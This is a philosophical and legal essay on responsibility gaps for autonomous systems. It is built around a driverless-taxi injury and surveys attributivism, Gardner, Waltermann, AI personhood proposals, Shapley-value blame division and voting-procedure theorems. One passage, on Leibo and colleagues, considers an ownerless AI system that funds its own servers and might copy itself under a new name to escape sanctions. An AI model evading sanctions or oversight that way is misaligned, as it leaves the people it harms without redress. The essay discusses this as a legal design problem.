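- **Existence.** Without a human practice of holding people responsible, nobody would be responsible for anything. The legal theorist Jaap Hage's attributivism includes a claim of this kind.
- **Freedom.** A community may set the rules of that practice as it likes, and whoever the rules name is responsible. (The freedom here belongs to the people who make the rules. It has nothing to do with free will.)

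Even if calling someone responsible is a way of accusing them, it does not follow that their responsibility depends on the accusation. "That mushroom is poisonous" is usually a warning, but the mushroom would be just as poisonous if nobody had ever learned to speak. Likewise, "He did it" could be a way of accusing someone who is responsible whether or not anyone says so.

The entailment fails in the other direction too. "This note is worth twenty euros" is an ordinary report, although no banknote would be worth anything if people did not accept it. The imputation reply is best served by this combination, in which a statement reports a fact that depends on what people accept or decide. A city council confers a status on the taxi company when it adopts the rule, and a newspaper that later prints "the company is responsible for the injury" reports a fact. The fact exists only because of the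 rule, but the newspaper could still get it wrong, for example by naming a different company. So a defender of the reply does not need ascriptivism.

People create statuses such as money and borders, but that doesn't mean they can make them however they please. Although money depends on what people think and do, a shopkeeper who decides that his twenty-euro note is worth fifty is mistaken, and a government that prints notes without limit will find that each one buys less. Two states can agree to move their border from a ridge to a river, but the agreement won't make the river any harder to cross, and it may be unjust to a village that the new border cuts in half.

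The imputation reply needs very little of this if the rule is only meant to make the company liable. It needs more if the rule is meant to make the company blameworthy, because someone could accept that blame depends on a human practice and still deny that a council can change that practice by a vote. If the council adopted the taxi rule, the pedestrian would not come to resent the engineers as a result, and there is no obvious reason why she should.

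### Whose job was it to water the plants?

Faroldi argues against the view that responsibility is a plain fact about the world because it depends on causation, which is itself a plain fact. The legal philosopher Michael Moore defends a similar view. He holds that metaphysics, not legal policy, determines when an action causes a harm, and that the law should make people liable only if they are morally responsible.

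Faroldi replies that people can be responsible for what they did not cause. An employer answers for an employee's wrongs, and an editor-in-chief for what a reporter writes. If the residents of an apartment block have to keep a shared kitchen clean, all of them are responsible when it is dirty, even if they had agreed that one of them would clean it. Moore could say these are not real cases of responsibility, but Faroldi thinks this would beg the question. However, the examples are mostly cases of liability. An employer who pays for harm caused by a careless driver need not deserve any blame, so the examples are weak evidence against a view about moral responsibility.

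His better argument is that even when a rule requires causation, somebody has to choose among the causes, since the causal chain has no natural end, as Kelsen had noted. Omissions make the problem worse. The plants would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them. Both failures are related to the plants' death in the same way, and we blame the gardener because watering them was his job.

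The same goes for the taxi accident. We can't single out the company from everyone whose acts and omissions led up to it without some view about who ought to prevent injuries by driverless cars, and we can't get that view by reconstructing the accident.

Some of Faroldi's cases are less convincing than others. In one, John has set a fire that is about to burn down Rachel's house when an earthquake flattens it. Faroldi thinks that deciding whether John must pay for the house requires an evaluation. But the causal facts seem enough to settle this, since the earthquake, not the fire, destroyed the house.

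The gardener example shows that responsibility is partly normative, but norms don't have to be made by people. The gardener presumably promised to water the plants, and many philosophers believe that breaking a promise is wrong whatever anyone's practice is. Sparrow also makes a normative claim when he argues that blaming the programmers would be unfair. Both sides of the debate can therefore accept Faroldi's conclusion, and it doesn't establish that a community can close the responsibility gap by adopting a rule.

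### What no rule can confer

In *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, Gardner (2008) describes a kind of responsibility that no rule can alter. He calls it basic responsibility, the ability to explain oneself by offering a justification or an excuse. The explanation can be bad, as long as it is intelligible as an account of one's reasons. Suppose A hits B, who falls and knocks C down. Unless B could have done something as he fell, such as shout a warning, he has no reasons to give, because he was only falling. If the blow instead provokes B into shoving C, whom he mistakes for A, B can explain himself, though not very well.

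Gardner contrasts this with consequential responsibility, which means bearing the unwelcome consequences that norms attach to wrongdoing, such as punishment or a duty to repair the harm. It is close to liability. A rule can impose it, remove it or place it on someone other than the wrongdoer.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg treated being a responsible agent as a competence that norms confer, just as they give a justice of the peace, but not a police chief, the power to marry people. Gardner objects that this account would allow a norm that made babies responsible and exempted everyone else. Officials could treat babies as if they were responsible, but that would be a legal fiction, since a baby cannot use a norm as a reason for doing anything.

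Hart's capacity responsibility avoids this mistake, but he thought the capacities matter morally because they are conditions of liability. Gardner thinks this is at best half the truth. Punishments and debts matter because they hurt, but holding someone liable also matters because it treats her as a person who can answer for what she does. So liability gets part of its importance from this more basic ability, which rules did not create.

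This limits what the taxi rule can do. It can make the company pay, but it can't turn the car into something that is able to account for the swerve. (A language model is a harder case, because it can write a justification on request. Whether the text would explain why the model acted as it did is not a question that a legislature can settle.)

Gardner also gives an example that should worry a defender of the rule. An insurer that pays for storm damage is liable but not consequentially responsible, because a storm violates no norm. When nobody at the taxi company was careless, its payment looks much like the insurer's. The defender can reply that a rule could also require the company to explain what happened, which its managers can do. That would make the company answerable for the injury, though still not for any wrong.

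### Being responsible and being held responsible

Gardner points out that "holding someone responsible" can mean either concluding that she is responsible or making her responsible. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon (2025) argue that much of the dispute over responsibility gaps comes from an old disagreement about which comes first, being responsible or being held responsible.

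On a response-independent view, facts about a person, such as her control and knowledge, make her responsible, and others may hold her responsible only if she already is. On a response-dependent view, the practice of holding people responsible determines who is responsible. Many philosophers find this view in P. F. Strawson's work on resentment and other "reactive attitudes", though he did not put it in those terms.

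Oimann and Tollon place Sparrow among those who start from what it is to be responsible and conclude that there is a gap. Others, such as Johannes Himmelreich, share his starting point but deny the gap. Himmelreich argues that a commander who cannot control what an autonomous weapon does can still control the risk of harm, and that this is enough control for responsibility. Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh start from the practice of holding people responsible, which they regard as flexible, and also deny the gap. Oimann and Tollon found no author who starts from the practice and accepts the gap, and they consider that combination highly improbable.

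A responsibility gap still looks coherent if holding people responsible comes before their being responsible. Suppose a community's practice excuses anyone who could not have foreseen a harm, but its members are outraged by the taxi accident and feel that someone should be responsible. By the standards of their own practice, nobody is, so they have a gap. They might be able to repair it by changing the practice. If being responsible comes first, a new rule can assign the costs, but it would be a mistake to conclude from the rule that the company was to blame.

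A well-known difficulty for the response-dependent view is that small children would not become responsible even if most people began to blame them as they blame adults. Defenders usually answer that a response has to be fitting as well as common. But the natural explanation for why blaming a three-year-old is unfitting is that she doesn't yet understand enough, and this relies on the capacities that the view was supposed to treat as secondary to our responses. Defenders can mention such capacities, as Oimann and Tollon note, but they have to explain their relevance through the responses themselves.

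Machines make the difficulty more pressing. A growing number of psychological studies find that people are willing to attribute moral responsibility to robots. Oimann and Tollon think this evidence threatens the response-dependent view most, because its defenders must take seriously the idea that robots are proper targets of blame. A defender can say that blaming the taxi is unfitting, but it is hard to see how she would defend this without mentioning something the taxi cannot do.

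They suggest that the two camps might find common ground in Michael McKenna's work. McKenna compares holding someone responsible to a conversation, and denies that either being responsible or holding responsible is more basic than the other. On this kind of view, a community might be able to decide whether "nobody could have foreseen it" excuses a taxi company, but still be unable to make the car responsible by agreeing to blame it.

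## How has the imputation view been applied to autonomous systems?

The legal theorist Jaap Hage argued in 2017 that a legal system could hold an autonomous machine liable for what it does, alongside or instead of its makers, owners and users. He reasons that humans are more like machines than people usually suppose, so if it makes sense to hold humans responsible, it can in principle make sense to hold a self-driving car or a share-trading program responsible too.

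Hage uses "responsible" in a narrow sense. An agent is responsible for a result if she is its cause and the result defines an act, as when someone closes a door and the door is then closed. He keeps "liable" for having to bear the consequences. His argument has four steps:

1. Acts, causation and responsibility do not exist independently of minds. People attribute them to one another within a practice.
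2. In principle, people can attribute them to anything, machines included.
3. Desert cannot limit what they attribute, because whether someone deserves to be liable depends on what she was capable of doing, and people attribute capacities too.
4. So the only question left is whether a given attribution has good consequences.

### From intentions to causes

Hage starts with the obvious difference between a driver and a driverless car, which is that the driver has intentions and a will. He grants for the sake of argument that the car has neither. But the driver's movements belong to the same chain of physical events as the car's, and Hage sees no evidence that an intention, considered as a conscious experience, affects anything in that chain. Brain states do affect it, and he thinks it quite likely that intentions have counterparts in the brain. (This concession is larger than he lets on. If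 a driver who means to hit someone has a different brain state from one who doesn't, there is a physical difference between them that a rule could sensibly take into account.)

Hage defends an "attributivist" view, on which we treat a person as acting intentionally when her behaviour is understandable and no outside force seems to have produced it. On the opposing "realist" view, which Hage isn't sure that anybody explicitly holds, when we say that someone acted intentionally we report something that exists whether or not anyone experiences it. Hage extends attributivism to acts, since a father who deliberately doesn't feed his baby has acted although his body did nothing, and then to causes, since lawyers pick out one event among many as the cause of some damage. He also applies it to responsibility. We can discover facts that give us grounds for attributing responsibility, but we can't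 discover the responsibility itself as we might discover a pond in a forest.

Hage says that because agency and responsibility depend on human minds, people could attribute them to anything and for any reason. They have attributed acts to gods, animals and organisations. Here he moves quickly from claiming that responsibility depends on a practice to claiming that a community may shape the practice as it likes. The second is a further claim, as the example of money showed.

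Hage thinks some attributions are more useful than others. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he says it makes sense to credit a system with beliefs and desires when this best explains and predicts its behaviour. For example, we can predict that a self-driving taxi will take a detour by assuming that it "knows" a road is closed and "wants" to reach its destination. This usefulness is a good reason to say that the taxi swerved, but not to make it pay damages, and Hage accepts that liability needs a separate justification. People predict the moves of chess programs in the same way without wanting to hold the programs liable.

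### The distracted driver

That reason could be desert. Hage thinks that pointing to existing law cannot establish desert, because the existence of a practice doesn't justify it. A defender of desert needs a fact from outside the practice, and the most promising is that the wrongdoer could have avoided the harm.

Hage explains "could have" using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. A person could have done something if she does it in at least one possible world. Which worlds count as possible depends on what we hold fixed. A heated metal bar could fail to expand if we hold only the laws of logic fixed, but not if we add the laws of physics. We can also hold particular facts fixed, such as that John has just dyed his hair brown, which rules out worlds where his hair is now red.

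Now take a driver who generally drives well and who has an accident because his children are quarrelling in the back seat. Could he have avoided it? Hage thinks that either way of answering leads to trouble:

- Suppose we hold every fact fixed, including the quarrel and the driver's state of mind. If determinism is true, he could not have done anything else. If it is false, what he did was arbitrary and so did not depend on him. In neither case does he deserve to be liable.
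- Suppose instead that we ignore the quarrel, as a court would, and consider only his general ability to drive. Then he could have avoided the accident. But we chose which facts to ignore, and that is a normative choice. His capacity is therefore something we attributed to him in the same judgement as his responsibility, so it can't serve as the ground for it.

Hage concludes that desert cannot justify holding anyone liable, human or machine. Liability must do some good, and he names three purposes it may serve: influencing the liable agent's future behaviour, influencing other agents, and satisfying people who want agents to bear the consequences of what they did.

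Holding machines liable would do little for most of the purposes that liability serves. Few people think a car deserves punishment, so making it liable would satisfy hardly anyone. Human drivers do not identify with cars and would learn little from the example, although Hage suggests they might infer that a legal system so strict with machines will certainly hold them liable too. Whether liability influences the machine itself depends on its design. A simple trading program cannot respond to the threat of liability. Its programmer might make it more cautious because it could become liable, but then the programmer is the one responding to the rule. The closest parallel with human beings would be a system that took its own possible liability into account. Hage knew of no working system like that in 2017, though he thought it quite likely that someone could already build one. AI agents based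 on language models can now read a liability rule and take it into account when planning, but a fine might not affect them, since they usually have no money of their own.

Hage therefore concludes that, in practice, making programmers or users liable may work better than making the system itself liable, and that the best choice may differ between systems and change over time. In the taxi case, having to pay would influence the company but not the car, so Hage's theory allows the city to hold the car responsible for the injury but gives it little reason to do so.

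### Is a capacity only something we attribute?

Compatibilists, who think that people can deserve blame even if determinism is true, have answers to both halves of the dilemma. They deny that the driver deserves blame only if he could have done otherwise with every fact held fixed. Hage relies on this assumption but does little to defend it. On a common compatibilist view, blame depends on whether the driver had a general capacity to recognise reasons and act on them.

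Hage would say that we attribute this capacity by ignoring some of the facts, but we ignore facts whenever we describe what something can do. When we call a sugar cube in a dry cupboard soluble, we ignore the dryness of the cupboard, but ignoring it doesn't make the sugar soluble. The distracted driver's capacity looks similar. If a passenger had shouted, he would probably have braked, whereas a driver having a seizure that came without warning would not. This difference would remain even if every court treated the two drivers alike.

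Hage is right that a norm is involved, because someone has to decide how much responsiveness is enough for blame. But setting that threshold doesn't determine how responsive an agent is.

Hage says that people attribute causes, but he allows that regular connections between events may exist independently of minds. He needs these connections because liability can serve the purposes he gives it only if it changes what people do. But the way a driver responds to warnings and other reasons is also a regular connection. If such regularities are real enough to justify liability by its effects, it is hard to see why they aren't real enough to make up a capacity.

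If Hage is right, a human taxi driver who hits a pedestrian while reading his messages doesn't deserve blame either, because on Hage's view nobody is blameworthy for any harm. This makes the gap universal, which is an odd result for a view meant to close it. Hage could reply that there is no gap if the intuition that someone ought to be blameworthy is an error. That reply is consistent, but it closes the gap for autonomous taxis only by denying that even murderers deserve blame. It also fits awkwardly with his appeal to popular satisfaction because, as he admits, people enjoy seeing wrongdoers bear the consequences only as long as they hold a belief about desert that he considers false.

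### Waltermann on three misconceptions

Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, reaches similar conclusions about the law but relies more on psychology and less on metaphysics. She rejects three claims: that the law cannot hold AI systems responsible because they are not "real" agents, that it should not do so for the same reason, and that doing so would let people use the machine to avoid responsibility.

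The claim about what the law can do is easy to refute. Medieval courts tried animals, and until 1957 a married woman in the Netherlands could not perform legal acts without her husband's consent. Legal agency has clearly not followed natural ability. (The Dutch example also shows how unjust a legal status can be, which is why the mere possibility of conferring one settles so little.)

Waltermann argues that our sense of being real agents is too unreliable to decide whether the law should impute responsibility to autonomous systems. She cites an experiment in which people unscrambled sentences. Of those whose sentences contained words about rudeness, 67% later interrupted a conversation, compared with 38% of a control group and 16% of those who had seen words about politeness. She also mentions that people became more competitive when a briefcase was present, that parole judges' rulings varied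 with the time since their last food break, and that in Benjamin Libet's experiments of the 1980s, brain activity built up before people were aware of intending to move.

Much of this evidence has replicated poorly. Psychologists call the supposed effects of the rude words and the briefcase social priming. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 70 close replications of such studies. In 94% of them the effect was smaller than in the original, and only 12 (17%) found a significant effect in the same direction. All 12 were among the 18 replications that involved an original author, so none of the 52 independent replications found such an effect. The rudeness experiment appeared in the same 1996 paper as a famous finding that people walk more slowly after reading words about old age. FORRT's *Replications & Reversals*, a public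 list of replication attempts, classes the walking effect as "reversed". The two original walking experiments had only 30 participants each.

The parole study is less clearly wrong. It covered 1,112 rulings in Israel, according to *Judicial breakfast as an external factor in judicial decision making in courts*. Critics have suggested that the judges may have ordered the cases by difficulty. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* also describes a simulation showing that a statistical artefact may inflate the effect if approving parole takes longer than refusing it. For example, a judge with ten minutes left before lunch might take a quick case and leave a long one until afterwards, so refusals would cluster before the break whether or not she was hungry. Tiredness may still matter, since the same paper studies it among credit officers at a bank, where an electronic system set the order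 of the cases and neither criticism applies.

Waltermann herself says the interpretation of Libet's results is debatable. In 2012 the neuroscientist Aaron Schurger and his colleagues proposed that the build-up reflects random fluctuations in brain activity that happen to cross a threshold. If so, it need not be a decision the brain has made in advance. Libet's participants also had no reason to move at one moment rather than another, so the experiment is a poor guide to what people do when they have reasons.

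Even if all these findings had held up, they would mainly show that people are bad at knowing why they act. A judge who doesn't realise that hunger affects her can still change her mind when a lawyer points out a mistake. But Waltermann's conclusion doesn't depend on the psychology. She claims only that not being a real agent isn't enough by itself to exempt a machine from legal responsibility, and that anyone who wants to exempt it must give a further argument. This seems right for liability, since the law already makes employers pay for acts they did not perform.

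In response to the worry that a company could avoid liability by shifting it to the machine, Waltermann points out that several parties can be liable for the same damage. Under the Principles of European Tort Law, a set of non-binding model rules, a victim can sometimes claim full compensation from any one of them. The city could make both the taxi and its company liable, and the pedestrian could collect everything from the company. This answers the worry, but it is unclear what the taxi's liability would add if the taxi owns nothing.

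### Law that stays on paper

Bartosz Brożek and Marek Jakubiec, also writing in 2017, offer the kind of further argument that Waltermann asks for. They agree with Hage that a legislature could write a rule making machines responsible, but predict that it would remain "law in books" and never become "law in action" because people could not make sense of it.

They argue that law has to use the everyday concepts with which people explain each other's behaviour, such as belief, intention and will. They imagine that a party of strict materialists wins an election and rewrites the criminal code to make it an offence to have elevated blood pressure in certain parts of the brain. Nobody could follow such a code, even if the science behind it were perfect. They think the idea of a responsible machine would also clash with our everyday concepts. In another thought experiment, we make friends with a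 likeable Mr Y and then learn that he is an android. They expect that most of us would stop feeling grateful for his help, or sorry for him when his boss mistreats him, and would think him no more blameworthy than a falling stone. They see companies as different because there are always human beings behind them.

This objection is a prediction about people, and there is little evidence for it. Waltermann expects the opposite, because people readily treat machines as having intentions and because law influences how people see the world. The studies that Oimann and Tollon discuss, in which people attribute moral responsibility to robots, also count against it. The objection also applies only to rules that treat a machine as the author of a wrong. A rule that makes the taxi company pay doesn't require anyone to think of the car as a person. Even a rule that made the car "liable" up to the value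 of a fund would be no harder to understand than car insurance.

The European Parliament had something like normative imputation in mind in 2017, when it called for a legal category of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, with a fund that manufacturers, programmers, owners and users would pay into. In *Philosophical Reflections on AI Responsibility*, Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin reject the idea even if it would compensate victims adequately. They hold that responsibility requires a degree of reason, freedom and autonomy that AI will lack for the foreseeable future. That is a good reason not to blame a robot, but a fund can compensate victims without anyone assuming that the robot meets these conditions.

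### Personhood as a bundle of obligations

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) are much less worried about the word "person". They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers to solve practical problems, and they think the community can confer some of these without the others. A machine might be subject to sanctions and able to make contracts without having a vote, and without anyone first having to decide whether it is conscious.

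Leibo and colleagues' main example is an AI system that earns enough money to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, the system keeps running for years, and then it causes harm. They argue that requiring every system to have a human sponsor would not be enough, because sponsors die, disappear or hide behind anonymous companies. Maritime law has dealt with a similar problem. A ship can cause great damage while its owner is abroad and out of reach, so a claimant can sue the ship itself. Officials can seize the ship, and if the owner doesn't defend the claim, a court can order its sale to pay the damages. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could likewise seize an ownerless system's money or "arrest" its software.

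The comparison works only up to a point. Unlike a ship, which is valuable and unique, software may have no resale value, and a system under sanction might copy itself and start again under a new name. To deal with copies, Leibo and colleagues propose a registry with identities that nobody can transfer and a reserve of money or insurance. They compare the reserve with the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman slave owner could give a slave to do business with, which capped the owner's liability. But somebody has to register the system and provide the reserve before the system starts running, so a duty on a person or a company still seems to come first. The problem of copies doesn't arise for the taxi, since everyone knows which company runs it.

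The Roman comparison raises another problem. Leibo and colleagues apply their view to moral as well as legal personhood and deny that either is a fact to be discovered. But Roman slaves were persons, and Roman law wronged them by treating them as property, whatever the community had agreed. A pragmatist can reply that a vocabulary that denies people dignity leads to terrible suffering, and Leibo and colleagues say something close to this. But the natural explanation of why this treatment was wrong appeals to what the slaves were like, which is the kind of fact the view tries to do without. The view is much more convincing as an account of who or what can be sued.

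### Can an optimising system respond to norms?

Kelsen thought that only a being with reason and will can be moved by the idea of a norm. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that today's language models cannot be governed by norms because of how developers train them. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings as a single score, and developers then train the first model to give answers with higher scores. The score combines accuracy, politeness and safety, so a gain in one can make up for a loss in another. The system will give up accuracy worth 100 points for 101 points of user satisfaction.

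Sarma argues that a being governed by norms must refuse to trade away some boundaries for any gain. It must also be able to stop when it is about to cross one, without first calculating that stopping scores higher. Unlike an optimising system, a human executive who chases earnings has this ability, even when she fails to use it. Sarma leaves open whether engineers could build another kind of system that meets both conditions, but denies that making an optimiser larger would ever be enough.

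The weak point in the proof is the premise that maximising a score determines everything such a system does. Developers used a score to train the model, but the finished model doesn't normally use that score when it answers a question. Sarma makes a similar distinction about humans, who evolved through selection for fitness but act on inherited mechanisms rather than maximising fitness from moment to moment. The same could be true of a trained model. If so, the proof fails, although language models may still lack the capacity for other reasons.

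Hage could also accept the whole argument without changing his mind. He wants liability to influence behaviour, and a system that trades everything off against everything else might respond very well to a fine if it had money and its training had given it a reason to keep that money.

Sarma then calls the responsibility gap a "mirage" that appears when people attribute partial agency to machines. Sarma argues that since the machine can bear no responsibility, all of it stays with the designers, deployers and operators. But the gap argument already includes the premise that the machine cannot be responsible, and it doesn't follow that some human is. To show that, Sarma has to either find fault with the humans, which is difficult in the taxi case, or rely on a rule that imputes the harm to them.

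### Hobbes and the random gun

In *Confounding Complexity of Machine Action*, Sætra (2021) finds such a rule in the work of the seventeenth-century political philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes distinguished between an author, who owns an action, and an actor, who performs it on the author's authority. Sætra argues that machines are at most actors. On this view, when the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016, the people who programmed it deserved the credit, although they could not have played those moves themselves. This resembles Kelsen's central imputation, extended to machines.

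Hobbes's actor needs authority, and nobody specifically authorised the taxi's swerve. Sætra responds that unpredictability is no excuse. He imagines someone who points a gun at the street and connects it to a program that picks 0 or 1 at random every minute and fires on 1. If a passer-by dies, the owner clearly can't excuse himself by telling the police that he had no idea when it would shoot. Sætra thinks that learning machines are more complex but no different in principle. He would hold the designers of opaque systems fully accountable for anything they cannot show was caused by something other than their designs.

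The gun, however, is a much easier case than the taxi. If the two numbers are equally likely, the chance of ten minutes without a shot is less than one in a thousand. The owner has no good reason to expose anyone to that danger, so he is reckless on any theory. The taxi company, by contrast, met every safety standard and was providing a useful service. The example does show that not knowing when a harm will happen is no excuse, which counts against the strict reading of the epistemic condition that Matthias needs. But it doesn't show that a company that took reasonable care is to blame for the accidents that still happen.

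For Sætra, how to deal with those accidents is a political question. A society could create "limited liability machines", modeled on limited companies, if it thought the benefits of innovation justified the risk, though he warns that people who don't bear the full cost of their machines' accidents will take more chances with them. The machine would then be liable for some harms because people had decided to limit their own liability. Under such a rule, the injured pedestrian could claim only what the taxi's own fund contained, and a city council might reasonably prefer to let her claim against the company.

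## Can a rule always name someone responsible?

A responsibility rule R works like a function that takes a harm h and returns R(h), the set of people or organisations that bear responsibility for it. A responsibility gap is a harm for which R(h) is empty.

As before, only harms for which it seems that someone should be responsible count, and people disagree about which harms those are.

Under Rule 1, which makes the taxi company pay for every injury its cars cause, R(h) always contains the company. Under Rule 2, which adds a lack of reasonable care, R(h) is empty for the pedestrian's broken leg. More generally, a rule that always names the deployer, meaning whoever put the system into use, has no gaps as long as every system has a deployer. An AI system that keeps running after its owner dies may not have one, so a complete rule would also need a fallback, such as a public fund. (Some statutes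 already name a default bearer.)

### Coverage and control

Say that a rule has full coverage if R(h) is never empty, and that it respects the control condition if it names only people who had sufficient control over the harm. Let C(h) be the set of people who had that control. Then:

1. If R respects the control condition, everyone in R(h) is also in C(h).
2. So if nobody had control over h, C(h) is empty, R(h) is empty too, and R lacks full coverage.

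The proof is trivial, and it doesn't show that any gaps exist. To show that, we need a harm that nobody controlled, and whether such harms exist depends on what "control" means. If it means being able to guarantee that the harm doesn't happen, whatever anyone else does, then the taxi company had control, because it could have left its cars in the garage. Matthias must have a more demanding sense in mind, in which giving up the machines doesn't count as controlling them.

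The same definition looks too demanding once several people are involved. Suppose three testers at the taxi company each notice a fault in a new version of the software. Stopping a launch takes at least two objections. All three stay silent, the new version goes out, and a car injures someone. No tester could have stopped the launch alone, so a rule that requires individual control names none of them. But any two could have stopped it, and "my objection wouldn't have been enough" is a poor excuse when all three give it.

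### Responsibility voids

Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, call an outcome like this a responsibility void if it results from what several individuals did but none of them is responsible for it. The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a much-discussed example. Suppose a committee will approve a launch only if the software is safe, legal and affordable. Each of its three members thinks the software fails on a different count. They vote on each question separately, each passes by two votes to one, and the committee approves a launch that all three members oppose. Pettit claims that none of them can be responsible for it.

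Duijf and Van De Putte report in *The problem of no hands* that others reply that there is no void if members are allowed to vote untruthfully. In my version of the case, any member could have stopped the launch by voting "no" on a second question, which would have overturned a narrow majority. But it is strange to hold people responsible for answering honestly.

In an earlier paper, Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, had already argued that claims of such shortfalls are too quick. Their own test for responsibility is weaker than full control. Besides being capable of acting intentionally and telling right from wrong, a person must meet two conditions:

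- **Causal contribution.** Her conduct was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome.
- **Avoidability.** She had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to the outcome in this way.

All three testers meet these conditions. Any two silences were enough for the launch to go ahead, and each tester's silence was a necessary part of such a pair. Each tester could also have objected. There is therefore no void, even though a single objection would not have stopped the launch.

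The test doesn't remove every void, however. Braham and van Hees describe two friends who agree to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and they go to different ones. Each contributed to the missed meeting, but neither had an option that was less likely to lead to it, so neither is responsible. (They could both have been responsible for forgetting to arrange a place, but that happened before the choice in the example.)

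Their main result concerns a further problem they call fragmentation. Suppose a hiring committee's vote is tied between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair breaks the tie for Ben. Ben and Alice are social choice theorists, and Charlie is an econometrician. On their account, Alice's supporter on the committee is responsible for the new colleague's field but not his gender, while Charlie's supporter is responsible for his gender but not his field. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the outcome.

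Braham and van Hees prove that, for a large class of procedures, a procedure without a dictator (someone who can force any possible outcome) can rule out voids only if it allows fragmentation. This would be a problem for anyone who wanted one person to be responsible for everything about an accident, but a victim might reasonably accept several people who are each responsible for part of it.

### Dividing the blame

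If the testers are to blame as a group, the Shapley value is one way to divide the blame among them. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperation. If the members of a group arrive one at a time in a random order, each member's share is the average amount she adds to the people already there, taken over all possible orders.

For the testers, count a group as worth 1 if its members could have stopped the launch and 0 otherwise. The first to arrive adds nothing, the second adds 1, and the third adds nothing. There are six possible orders, and each tester comes second in two of them, so each gets a share of one third. In general, if v(S) is the worth of a group S and there are n people in all, person i's share is

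> the sum, over every group S that contains i, of (|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n! × [v(S) − v(S without i)].

Here |S| is the number of people in S. For each tester, only the two pairs that contain her make a difference, and each has weight 1/6.

The shares need not be equal. Suppose that stopping the launch takes an objection from the chief tester and at least one of her two colleagues. The chief's objection is now the one that stops the launch in four of the six orders, so she gets two thirds of the blame and her colleagues get one sixth each.

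*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) uses the Shapley value to apportion blame in this way. In its opening example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and all the fish will die if at least ten of them overfish. Each fisherman expects that at least ten others will overfish anyway, so he does too, and the fish die. The fishermen are clearly to blame as a group, but each has almost no blame individually because none of them could have made much difference.

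Friedenberg and Halpern therefore measure the group's blame first. It depends on how much the group could have lowered the probability of the harm by coordinating, and is reduced according to how difficult coordinating would have been. Fishermen have little blame as a group if no two of them speak the same language, because coordinating would be very difficult, but they have a lot if they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing.

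They then require that the individual shares add up to the whole group's blame, that renaming people doesn't change their shares, and that a person's share doesn't fall if her contribution to every group's blame stays the same or rises. The Shapley value is the only division that meets all three requirements.

They also work through an example in which a committee of seven fails to pass a bill everyone thinks should pass. One member who voted "no", and who faced a high cost for changing her vote, has a degree of blame of about 0.073. Another, with the same beliefs but a lower cost, has a degree of about 0.120. A member who voted "yes" still has a degree of about 0.022, because she could have put pressure on the others.

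The requirement that the shares add up is the most doubtful. Friedenberg and Halpern mention the philosopher David Cooper's comparison of collective responsibility to a stew whose flavour nobody can divide among its ingredients. Also, if there had been 101 testers and a majority had to object, each silent tester would get less than 1% of the blame. It is hard to believe that a tester who ignores a dangerous fault becomes almost innocent because a hundred colleagues ignored it too, though this would be a sensible way to split a bill for damages.

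*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends Shapley shares to games that involve chance. It also shows how to compute stable strategies in which agents trade off responsibility against expected reward. Under this approach, an agent may accept responsibility if the reward is large enough, which again suits damages better than blame.

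More importantly for the taxi case, the Shapley value can only divide blame that the group already has. If nobody at the company could have lowered the probability of the swerve at a reasonable cost, the group's blame is close to zero and so is everyone's share. The group's blame also depends heavily on how we describe the harm, and the formula doesn't specify which description to use. The probability that this pedestrian would be hit on this day was tiny, so keeping the cars in the garage would have reduced it by very little. The probability that a large fleet would injure somebody during the year may have been close to 1, so keeping the cars in the garage could have reduced it a lot.

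### Can a better procedure close the gap?

Another response is to design procedures so that someone always has control. Several recent computer science papers study this idea using a strict definition. An agent is *counterfactually responsible* for an outcome if, at some point, she had a strategy that would have guaranteed a different outcome whatever the others did.

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, apply this definition to the launch of American nuclear missiles. The president must authorise the launch, and then two officers must turn their keys at the same time. If the missiles are launched, all three are responsible, since any of them could have prevented the launch. But suppose an enemy attacks and the president decides not to strike back. She could not have guaranteed a strike, because an officer might have refused to turn a key. So by this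 definition nobody, including the president, is responsible for the lack of a strike.

They prove that a yes-or-no procedure in which everyone can see what has happened so far has no gaps exactly when it is an "elected dictatorship". In such a procedure, however the process unfolds, there is a point at which one person can force either outcome. For example, a dean who may either decide a question herself or hand it to a committee is responsible even for what the committee decides, because she could have decided otherwise. The result holds partly because two people can't both have the power to force opposite outcomes at the same moment.

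The theorem requires someone to be responsible whichever way the decision goes, so it doesn't prove that committees must leave a gap when only one outcome is harmful, as is often the case. If the company gave every tester a veto, each of them would be responsible for any dangerous launch, and none would be a dictator. But nobody would be responsible for blocking a safe and useful launch. The theorem also fails when there are three possible outcomes instead of two. When people can't see everything that has happened, they must also know which strategy would work to be responsible, and the procedures without gaps are no longer exactly the elected dictatorships.

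Another drawback of giving everyone a veto is that several people are responsible at once, and each can blame the others. Computer scientists call this diffusion of responsibility. According to *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025), a procedure in which people decide one after another can avoid diffusion only if it is an elected dictatorship.

The order in which people act can also affect who is responsible. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) imagine a dance team that must send a man and a woman in costumes of the same colour to an opening ceremony. Ann, Bob and Charles each choose red, white or blue without talking to each other, and no two match. Nobody could have guaranteed a match, so there is a responsibility gap. If Bob and Charles choose first and Ann chooses last, she can always match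 one of them, so she alone is responsible for a failure. If Ann chooses first, there is still no gap, but both men are responsible.

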